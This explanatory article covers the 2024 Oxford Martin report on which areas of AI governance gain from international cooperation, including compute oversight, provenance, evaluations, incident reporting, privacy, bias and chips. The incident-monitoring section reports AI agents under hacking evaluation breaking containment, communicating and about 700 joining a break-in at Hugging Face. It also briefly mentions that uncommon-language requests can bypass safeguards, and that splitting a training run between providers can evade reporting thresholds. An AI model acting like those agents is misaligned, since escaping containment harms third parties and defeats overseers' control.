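# What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance? The 2024 Oxford Martin report

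## What does the report ask, and how does it decide?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, and the authority of a country's statutes and regulators largely ends at its border, but the companies that build the most capable systems offer them worldwide. Since the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments have discussed how much of this work they should do together. Internationalisation means moving the governance of an issue, wholly or partly, from single states to cooperation between states.

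*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the issues that need to be internationalised from those that do not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the report on 13 November 2024. Claire Dennis is the first of its 17 authors. According to the Centre for Future Generations' notice of the report, six organisations collaborated on it: the Centre itself, the Oxford Martin School, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for Law and AI, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and SaferAI.

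Dennis and colleagues start from the premise that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that "not all AI issues require cooperation at the international level". They therefore first ask which issues would benefit enough to justify it. Other work had started with the design of international arrangements. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), for instance, explored the certification of whole jurisdictions. Robert Trager, Lennart Heim and Anka Reuel co-wrote both that paper and the Oxford report.

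### The nine policy areas

The report covers three groups of issues. Data governance concerns the information that developers use to build AI models and that people enter into them. Compute governance concerns the computing power that developers need in large amounts to train and run a model. Model governance concerns the model itself, including how its developer tests it and what happens when it causes harm. Dennis and colleagues examine nine policy areas across these groups and find strong benefits from internationalisation in five.

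| Policy area | What it concerns | Benefit of internationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for companies, usually cloud companies, that rent out large amounts of compute | Strong |
| Content provenance | Information on where a text, image, sound or video came from, including whether AI made it | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Strong |
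| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of harm or near-harm from AI | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures by which developers find, assess and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Information on where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who obtains the specialised chips that AI needs | Lower or mixed |
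| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups of people by AI systems | Lower or mixed |

The finding that the benefits are "lower or mixed" in those four areas still leaves room for some cooperation. The Centre for Future Generations goes beyond this finding in its notice, advising that governance in those areas should develop either nationally or with less internationalisation.

Dennis and colleagues base their ratings on four factors that generally give states a reason to govern AI together: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. These factors involve quite different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

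### Cross-border externalities

A cross-border externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the state where the activity takes place. Because a government answers to its own residents, it tends to count the harm a safety rule would prevent at home and ignore the harm it would prevent abroad. It therefore regulates less than it would if it counted both.

AI makes such spillovers common because a few countries supply most of the models that the rest of the world uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that began at the Bletchley summit, attribute 64.5 per cent of the notable models developed in 2024 to the United States and 24.2 per cent to China. They use sexual images made without consent as an example of harm to someone other than the developer or its customer. If the victim lives in a different country from the developer,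 the government with the most direct authority over the company does not answer to the victim. Similarly, when hospitals and banks in many countries build on the same model, a technical flaw in it can reach all of them.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global AI initiatives to these externalities and to the fact that AI development itself takes place across several countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent and more severe.

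An example with invented numbers, not taken from the Oxford report, shows why states may fail to deal with an externality even when all of them would gain from doing so. Two states are each considering a safety rule. A state that adopts the rule loses 4, but the rule prevents harm worth 3 in that state and 3 in the other. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 1. If both act, each avoids harm worth 6, half of it because of the other state's rule, and has a net gain of 2.

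| | State B adopts the rule | State B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **State A adopts the rule** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **State A does not** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

If State B adopts the rule, State A gets 2 by adopting it too and 3 by staying out. If B stays out, A loses 1 by adopting the rule and gets nothing by staying out. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it stays out, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay out and get nothing, although each could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the states only exchange promises, each still gains by breaking its word, but a penalty will solve the problem if it is larger than the 1 that a state gains by cheating and the other state can detect the breach.

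An externality calls for cooperation only when the rule against it costs more than the harm it prevents at home but less than the harm it prevents everywhere. In the example, the cost of 4 lies between 3 and 6. If the rule prevented harm worth 5 at home, each state would adopt it without cooperation, since the benefit would exceed the cost. A rule that prevented only 3 in total would not be worth adopting.

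AI development is more lopsided than this, since few countries produce leading models. Suppose State A hosts all the developers, and a rule that costs it 4 prevents harm worth 1 at home and 5 in State B. The two states together still gain from the rule. But B has no developers, so it can't offer a rule of its own in exchange, and A will act only if B makes up its loss of 3 with money or some other concession. B could give up to 5 without ending up worse off. Many actual negotiations may look more like this case than the first.

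### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means moving activity to a state with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. *AI regulation*, an article on how governments and companies compete over the rules for AI, first models it as a simple three-step game. A government decides whether to regulate conduct it considers harmful to its citizens. Companies then adapt their products to comply, or try to avoid the rule through arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or replaces its local rule with one that applies across borders. One possible outcome is no regulation at all.

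Compute is a clear example, because a developer does not need to be near the machines it uses. If one state requires cloud companies to check any customer who rents enough compute to train a powerful model, a developer who dislikes the check can rent from a company in another state, train the model there, and still sell it to residents of the first. The first state then bears the cost of its rule but prevents very little harm. In the numerical example, a state that acted alone lost 1. If the harmful activity moved abroad and the harm still reached that state, its loss would grow towards the full cost of 4.

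Fear of arbitrage can hold governments back before any company has moved. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important. They may therefore face a trade-off between advancing their own industry and adopting safety measures that would slow it, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable measures. United Nations University warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom". It attributes this danger partly to international frameworks, national rules and industry standards, which often develop separately and sometimes fit together badly.

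It is hard to judge the size of the danger from arguments about incentives alone. Companies also choose a location for its electricity, staff and customers, and a state with a big enough market can make compliance a condition of selling there. But if several states extend their rules abroad like this, a company may face several sets of obligations at once. *AI regulation* describes this as a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, and suggests that it may lead to pressure to harmonise rules within clubs of states. Even then, one well-equipped state outside a club may be enough to host whatever the club's members restrict.

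### Uneven governance capacity

States also differ in how much expertise, money and authority they have to regulate AI, so even if two governments want the same rule, only one may be able to apply it.

Testing is the clearest instance. To check a developer's claims about a model, a government needs specialists, compute and access to the model, and few governments have all three. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside scientists cannot repeat the work to see what the developer did, and the leading companies hold internal systems more capable than those they release, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that too few institutions can independently test and challenge the most advanced AI, and that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the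 evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis wrote the article in response to a September 2026 call from leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and access to scientific expertise. Some of those countries are rich, so there is evidently a gap in capacity between governments and companies as well as between wealthy and poor states.

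A state with good evaluators has reason to care about states that have none. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that a request in a language that was uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past those safeguards. A national institute that tests only in its own widely spoken language would miss this weakness, and a country whose people speak the uncommon language may have no institute at all. Anyone with a translation tool can exploit the weakness from anywhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also lists unequal national capacities for oversight among the reasons to expect more cross-border harm.

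Penalties would be pointless against a government that lacks evaluators, because it cannot produce them under threat. It needs assistance, which could be training, money, shared test methods or joint evaluations with a better-equipped partner.

### Interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of different states' rules and technical standards to work together. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for technical protocols on the model of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes what happens without it. One state may class an AI system as low risk while another classes it as high risk. The developer is then unsure what it must do, goes through duplicate assessments and may find it harder to offer the system across the border. These problems can arise even if neither state is careless or selfish.

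The incentives differ from those of the safety rule. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that two states can each adopt standard X or standard Y, and that each gains 2 if they match and nothing if they do not. Once both have adopted X, a state that switched to Y would lose its 2. Neither state gains by cheating, so there is hardly any need for a penalty. They only have to choose the same standard.

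States can still struggle to agree on which standard to share. If State A's companies already build to X, A might gain 3 from a common X and only 1 from a common Y, with the figures reversed for B. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each will hold out for its own standard. *Position* raises a related concern about who chooses the standards, because those meant to promote safety may entrench dominant companies and shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries, which cannot easily afford to comply. The paper therefore asks for open standards that are cheap to implement, together with help with capacity.

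A government that wants to act on the Oxford ratings has to know which factor is causing a problem. Externalities and arbitrage call for commitments with monitoring and some penalty for breach. Weak capacity calls for assistance, and incompatible rules call for agreement on a standard. A single policy area may need all of these. For example, common test methods for AI models do little good in a country with nobody to run the tests, and a government that can run them may still be tempted to be lenient with its own companies.

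### What cooperation costs

Bengio and colleagues weigh these reasons to cooperate against the drawbacks of international coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different kinds of regulation, and can involve long negotiations among countries whose priorities and values differ. States may also lose some flexibility to fit rules to their own culture, economy and institutions.

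Losing the chance to experiment is serious because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. For example, some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers can now also improve results by using more compute when a model produces its answers, which Bengio and colleagues note may undermine these thresholds. A single country can amend its own threshold, but the parties to a treaty would have to renegotiate theirs while AI capabilities improve from month to month.

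Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, looked for lessons in the history of environmental, trade and security regimes. They found that efficiency and political power favour a central body for AI, while the risk of a slow and brittle institution weighs against it. They also note that deep rules are hard to combine with adequate participation, because demanding obligations tend to keep states away. This makes arbitrage hard to prevent, since companies can move to the many countries outside a strict agreement, while a loose agreement with many members may not restrain them much in any country. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, adds that harmonisation could benefit multinational corporations and that diversity among national rules is not harmful in itself.

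Such costs can reverse the answer in the numerical example. Two states that adopted the safety rule together gained 2 each. If negotiating and policing their agreement costs each of them 1, they should still go ahead. If it costs 3, they are better off without it. With a smaller spillover, where the rule prevents harm worth 2 abroad instead of 3, each state would gain only 1 from joint adoption, before subtracting these costs. Because the answer varies with the rule, it makes sense to rate policy areas one by one, as Dennis and colleagues do, instead of giving a general verdict on whether AI needs international governance.

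The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the Oxford report for its list of four cross-border problems: externalities, arbitrage, uneven capacity and interoperability. The framework has therefore reached a document whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The citation is weak evidence that the framework is right, because the two teams overlap. Stephen Clare, the Oxford report's second author, was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 report, and Malcolm Murray, another of the 17 Oxford authors, led one of its chapters. The passage citing the Oxford report also uses only the four factors, not the ratings of the nine areas, and it leaves open where coordination is required and what form it should take.

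Even a beneficial agreement may be hard to reach. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, political incentives and timing problems make meaningful international governance in advance "nearly impossible", and would focus instead on improving how states react once AI with very large effects on society is in use. This objection is strongest where the case for cooperation rests on externalities or arbitrage, because each state then has reasons both to want the agreement and to break it. It is much weaker for a common technical standard, which a state would follow for its own convenience.

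## Which five areas does the report say gain most from international governance?

Dennis and colleagues give five areas high ratings in their abstract but do not say which factors explain each rating. Lennart Heim and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the report, make a fuller argument about compute providers in a separate paper. For the other four areas, the likely factors can be inferred from how each activity works.

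### Compute-provider oversight

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which developers often rent from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Like a bank, the cloud company deals directly with customers whom a government wants to watch, and knows things about them that the government does not. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving compute providers legal duties similar to those of banks. The duties would concern only the few customers with enough compute to build or run the most capable systems.

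Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft with guards, access controls and firewalls. As a record keeper, it records who used how much compute, which helps investigators after an accident. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their activity matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off compute, for example when a developer starts a very large training run without giving the government the notice the law requires.

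Some of this is much easier than the rest. Providers already keep detailed records for billing, and they can already close an account. Their security will probably stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers with the backing of a state. And they cannot pick out one dangerous model and shut it down unless they look at the customer's code or data, which their terms of service generally forbid. What they can see falls into five groups:

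| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment data | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements of single machines | How hard the chips and memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
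| Contents of the work | Code, training data | No | Not applicable |

A large training run leaves a recognisable pattern in these measurements. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and have little contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but they doubt that it would do as well in commercial data centres, where the work is more varied. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. If the law covered 5 of 1,000 large jobs, the software would flag nearly all of those 5, together with about 50 jobs that the law doesn't cover.

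The amount of compute is easier to establish than its purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which draws on Heim and colleagues, multiplies four numbers: the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the seconds of activity and the number of chips. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of it for 60 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ that the United States chose in 2023. But if a customer split the run equally between two cloud companies, each would see a total well under the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, and to share information with each other. If the two companies are in different countries, both governments must consent to that sharing.

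The United States had begun to put part of this into practice. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters. It also called for US cloud companies to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024 the department proposed rules that would make providers verify foreign customers' identities. Heim and colleagues considered the scheme incomplete, partly because American developers would report on themselves without any provider checking their figures.

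President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and little of the scheme survived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats it as proof that reporting by cloud companies is workable, while conceding that nobody tested the reports against customers who were trying to cheat. That seems generous, given that the order lasted less than 15 months and the customer-identification rule was still listed as only a proposal in the AGORA policy database's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, whose summary is based on a March 2025 copy.

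In November 2026 the United States brought a rule on remote computing into force, though for a different purpose. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units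 of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading training run needs.

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not what it trains, so it does not replace the records that Heim and colleagues wanted. BIS (2026) justified the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, which shows that compute arbitrage is a practical concern for governments.

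Heim and colleagues fear the same thing for safety rules. The riskiest projects have the most reason to leave a state with strict oversight, which could then no longer monitor them. Large providers also operate in many countries and can face contradictory laws. The European Court of Justice has twice overturned arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Customers may also fear that governments will use oversight as a cover for spying. As one remedy, the paper suggests that the provider report to an allied customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

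Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, as a model for wider cooperation. Countries that ignore its standards risk losing easy access to the US banking system. In a similar scheme for compute, countries that refused to oversee their providers could lose access to advanced chips, a penalty that a simple exchange of promises lacks. But the scheme would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making those chips, and it could harm the American chip industry. Some states might still offer light rules to attract investment, much as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Others have little compute to oversee. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins stress in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that countries differ greatly in their ability to use this kind of governance, since it relies on compute within a state's own territory.

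Even a complete international scheme would be vulnerable to false reports from domestic companies. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements create unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection.

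### Content provenance

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, lists content provenance tools among the measures against deceptive media. These tools can show the origin of a piece of content and any later changes to it.

A label is a note inside an image file that records where the image came from. The camera or AI system that produces the image adds the label and signs it with a cryptographic key, so that later changes to the label can be detected. Labels are easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without the label and a platform may strip such data from files when users upload them.

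A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can shift many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a text generator can slightly favour certain words. Both leave a statistical pattern that software can detect and that is unlikely to arise by chance. The pattern survives a screenshot, though heavy editing or rewording can weaken it. Detecting it usually requires knowing which pattern to look for.

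That requirement makes interoperability the most obvious reason for a high rating. If 10 developers each use their own watermark and 20 platforms want to recognise all of them, someone has to build and maintain 200 connections. With a shared format, each developer and platform adapts once, for a total of 30 adaptations. Gaps in the system can also cause harm, because users accustomed to labels on AI images may take an unlabelled one as real when the platform has not installed the right detector.

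States can cause the same problem as companies. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act calls for machine-readable marks. Unless the technical formats match, a video that complies with the law in the country where it was made may appear unmarked in another. ITU therefore advises regulators to help develop and align standards, especially through multilateral forums, but its advice is not binding.

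There is also an externality, because a fake video made in one country can mislead voters or ruin a reputation in another. Common formats will do less about this, because someone who intends to deceive can use a model that adds no watermark. A shared standard therefore mainly helps people recognise content from developers who cooperate.

### Model evaluations

Few governments can test leading models, so many would have to rely on results from elsewhere. To do so safely, they need to know what method the tester used, because small differences in method can change the results.

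Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt will usually see it fail. If another institute allows 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The two institutes may report opposite conclusions about whether the model has the ability, although both did their work correctly. The tools the model may use and the wording of the instructions can affect the result as much as the number of attempts.

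Shared methods would allow mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's test instead of repeating it. A developer that sells in five countries could then need one assessment instead of five, and a country without an institute could use the result. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes progress towards mutual recognition of standards as slow. It proposes borrowing from the international standards for aviation and shipping and from the recognition arrangements of the International Organization for Standardization.

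If mutual recognition requires every state to accept every other state's results, developers will take their models to the most lenient tester. Recognition would therefore have to depend on some check of the testers. It would also help if outsiders could confirm that a test took place. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies cannot currently confirm this without access to a customer's code or data, but that special hardware may eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular evaluation while keeping everything else secret.

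The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024, has started the groundwork. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In 2025, members ran joint tests in ten languages and tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These exercises were meant to improve testing methods and did not oblige any government to accept another's assessment of a model.

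### Incident monitoring

A company that reports an accident with its AI faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and foreign governments that learn from the report. Companies and states are therefore likely to share too little. They also need common definitions, because reports from different countries can't be combined if each country counts different things.

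A July 2026 break-in shows how this works without a common system. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people around the world share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

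Several authorities then took an interest. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News. By then the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, although some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly that month. Nearly five months had passed since the break-in, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the authorities were working from a shared report of what had happened.

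The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software compiles it from news articles, so it is useful for tracking which kinds of harm reach the press. It cannot find an accident that no journalist has heard about, make a company hand over its logs, or warn a regulator before the story is public. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigation revealed the number of agents and their communications, which a scan of the news could not have uncovered.

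The OECD also released a common framework for reporting incidents in early 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls it a step towards standardised and interoperable reporting worldwide. The framework addresses the problem of definitions but gives companies no new reason to report. To create one, states would need to agree on a duty to report and on who may see the results.

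### Risk management protocols

Three instruments on risk management that cover much of the AI industry differ mainly in whom the developer answers to.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Who receives the results | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Set limits on acceptable risk, assess the most capable models before release, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
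| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Consider risks from the technology, its uses and its wider effects on society, and apply suitable countermeasures | No special recipient | Guidance |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Answer common questions about how they identify and manage risks | The public, through the OECD | Voluntary |

The Hiroshima framework has the widest political support. ITU counts 49 jurisdictions that endorse the code of conduct behind it, which calls for risk-based evaluations and public reports on leading systems. These reports let customers and researchers compare companies, but nobody has to approve them, and a company can describe an excellent procedure that it seldom follows. The EU code is more demanding because a regulator receives the developer's assessment and can ask questions about it, but it applies only to developers that offer their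 models in the EU.

As with other safety rules, externalities and the fear of losing business to states with looser rules probably matter here. Interoperability probably matters too, because a developer with customers in Europe, China and the G7 countries has to describe much the same work in several ways.

The instruments have enough in common that governments could partly align them. For example, the European code and the Chinese framework both list loss of human control over AI and AI help with making biological or chemical weapons as risks to consider. Governments could fairly easily agree on a common format for describing such risks, since it would save everyone work. Agreeing on how much risk is acceptable would be much harder, because each government might then have to hold back a model that its own companies were ready to sell.

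## Why are privacy, training data, chips and bias rated lower?

Dennis and colleagues describe the benefits of cooperation in these four areas as "lower or mixed", but they do not specify in their abstract which description fits which area. Lower benefits are smaller than those in the five leading areas, though they may still be worth having. If the benefits are mixed, cooperation could help a great deal with one part of an area and hardly at all with another.

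The ratings alone do not justify the Centre for Future Generations' advice to govern these areas nationally or with less internationalisation. A small benefit is a reason to leave an issue to national governments only if the drawbacks of cooperation outweigh it, and a mixed benefit may justify an agreement on part of the problem. A government that followed this advice might, for example, pass up a common format for describing training data because countries disagree about copyright.

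### Data privacy

Governments disagree about when companies may send personal data abroad. The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) sorts the existing rules into three types.

| Type of rule | How personal data may leave the country | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Mostly without prior approval, under voluntary industry standards | United States, APEC | No guaranteed minimum of protection |
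| Conditional | Freely, once the sender meets legal safeguards | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Compliance work that can slow digital trade |
| Limited | With government approval, often with a duty to store data at home | China, Russia | Strict approval and storage requirements |

The open type of rule treats privacy as a consumer right, the conditional type is based on the rights of the person the data describe, and the limited type puts national security first. A worldwide privacy law would have to choose among these purposes. A government can also do much to protect its own residents' privacy without a treaty by setting conditions on the export of their data. The EU, for instance, lets data go to countries whose laws it considers adequate. Both points probably help explain the lower rating.

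In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 official documents from four international forums. They found that the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) tend to treat data as a national resource to protect. The G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China, treat it as a resource for innovation that should circulate. Turobov and colleagues attribute the difference to economic position. Companies such as Google and Microsoft improve their models with data from around the world, and their home economies collect much of the profit. African and Southeast Asian governments see foreign companies train AI on their residents' data and sell the AI back to them. Turobov and colleagues conclude that no single framework can reconcile the two views, and they suggest "data bridges" for particular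 purposes, such as sharing health data in a pandemic.

The contrast is less sharp in the African Union's own text. The Union defines data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in, or passing through, its national internet infrastructure. But it also wants data to move freely within Africa, and warns that storing all data at home can expose it to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. Some African countries also lack enough data centres to do so. *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, by King'ori, Quee and Dorwart, distinguishes the Union's support for sovereignty from its caution about data localisation, meaning laws that require local storage. Some member states still impose such laws, according to ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy.

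APEC's members also differ on data transfers. In July 2026 they promised to "facilitate cross-border data flows", which APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) calls critical to AI development. But China, which hosted the meeting, has some of the tightest limits on these transfers, according to the African Union. The statement is therefore a poor guide to what members' laws allow.

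*When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues for more cooperation. Large companies can afford a legal team for each jurisdiction, but a mid-sized one may have to leave some markets or risk breaking the law. To avoid penalties for improper data transfers, companies have started to keep data in separate regional systems, each with its own compliance work. An AI developer must then either train on data from fewer places, which makes the model less accurate, or pay for systems in several countries. Splitting up the data may also give hackers more places to attack.

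The post's main example is the €290 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber for sending European drivers' data to the United States without sufficient safeguards. Uber had argued that it needed no transfer arrangement because its American and European companies controlled the data jointly. The case shows why a company might prefer to store data locally, but it concerned one law rather than a conflict between two. An international agreement would have helped only if the United States had offered more protection or the EU had demanded less, so negotiators would have faced the same disagreement about values.

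Even so, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a global framework for data flows and data interoperability in 2024, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Such a framework could help regulators, who find it harder to investigate a misuse of data once the data are abroad.

### Data provenance

Countries also disagree about what training data a developer may use. Records showing that a developer copied a million news articles from the web might be evidence of copyright infringement in one country and of ordinary practice in another.

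Content provenance has a high rating and data provenance a lower one. This may be because platforms around the world need to recognise AI-generated content, while a record of training data mainly concerns the developer, regulators, and the people whose work or personal information the developer used.

*Position* nevertheless argues for a shared format, a machine-readable label modelled on food nutrition labels, with comparable measures of bias, energy consumption and data provenance. The label would accompany an AI system across borders. It could state where the data came from and under what licence, and each country could decide whether the use was lawful. Governments could agree on such a label much more easily than on copyright.

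The African Union's concern about foreign companies exploiting local data also gives some states a reason to want cooperation on data use. A government that suspects a foreign developer of using its residents' data cannot check without the developer's records, which are usually outside that government's jurisdiction. The developer's home government could require disclosure, but it would probably want something in return.

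### Bias mitigation

Before regulators can test an AI system for bias, they must decide which groups to compare and what counts as equal treatment. Caste is an obvious category in India but would mean little in most European countries. The African Union's commitments on AI bias, which Turobov and colleagues quote, mention the gap between rural and urban people as well as gender and culture.

Even regulators who agree on the groups can disagree about fairness. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, so it satisfies a rule that creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of approval in both groups but breaks one that requires equal approval rates. To approve 50 per cent of each group, the bank would have to turn down 10 people in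 A who would repay and lend to 10 in B who would not. A legislature that blames the gap on past discrimination may think this worthwhile, while another may think it unfair to the 10 people in A, and no technical standard can settle their disagreement.

The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale, manage their risks, arrange for human oversight and monitor them after sale. Preventing discrimination is one of the Act's aims, and providers that don't comply may be penalised or have to withdraw their product. ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance recommends that companies deploying AI have safeguards against decisions that worsen existing discrimination, but lets them choose which ones.

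Turobov and colleagues regard such approaches as "functionally equivalent", meaning that different tools can achieve similar results. On this view, states do not need identical rules, but each should show the others that its own rules achieve the intended result. That is a sensible basis for negotiation, but there is little evidence of equivalence, because policy documents record what governments intend and cannot show, for example, that a loan applicant in Jakarta gets as fair a decision as one in Paris.

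Purely national governance also has a drawback when companies build a model in one state and sell it in many. According to an article in Diplomatic Courier, if developers come mainly from one language group or culture, their biases can enter every model that others build on their work. A hospital in Kenya that adapts an American model can test it on local patients, but it probably cannot inspect the original training data or afford to train a replacement. The EU's market is big enough to make a developer fix the problem, but a small country may have to accept the model as it is or do without it.

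Governments could share the testing and still keep their own definitions of fairness. In the loan example, a common report could give both the overall approval rates and the rates among applicants who would repay, and each regulator could apply its own rule. The label in *Position* could include these figures. Importing countries would have to supply some of the test cases, because a developer in California may not know which groups matter in Indonesia. "Mixed" therefore seems to fit bias better than the other word in the rating.

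### Chip distribution

A few states already control who gets advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists this concentration as one of the features that make compute attractive for governance. Another is excludability, which means that a supplier can keep chips from a buyer. This is much harder with data or a published model that anyone can copy.

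Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the United States uses this power to slow China's AI development and gain time for its own. Chatham House also reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, while the Chip Security Act was going through Congress. That act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

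Even the United States can achieve only so much alone, because other countries make some of the essential equipment. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key chipmaking machines, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. Some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared that China would retaliate and that Japan would lose Chinese customers. But an arrangement with a few allies is very different from one that includes China, because it is meant to put China at a disadvantage.

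A supplier might prefer restricting chip exports to joining a global agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the restrictions give it a lead worth 3 over a rival but lose it sales worth 1, for a net gain of 2. Under a treaty that let every state with adequate safety rules buy chips, it would keep the sales but give up the lead. Its only gain would be safer AI abroad, so it would join only if it valued that at more than 2.

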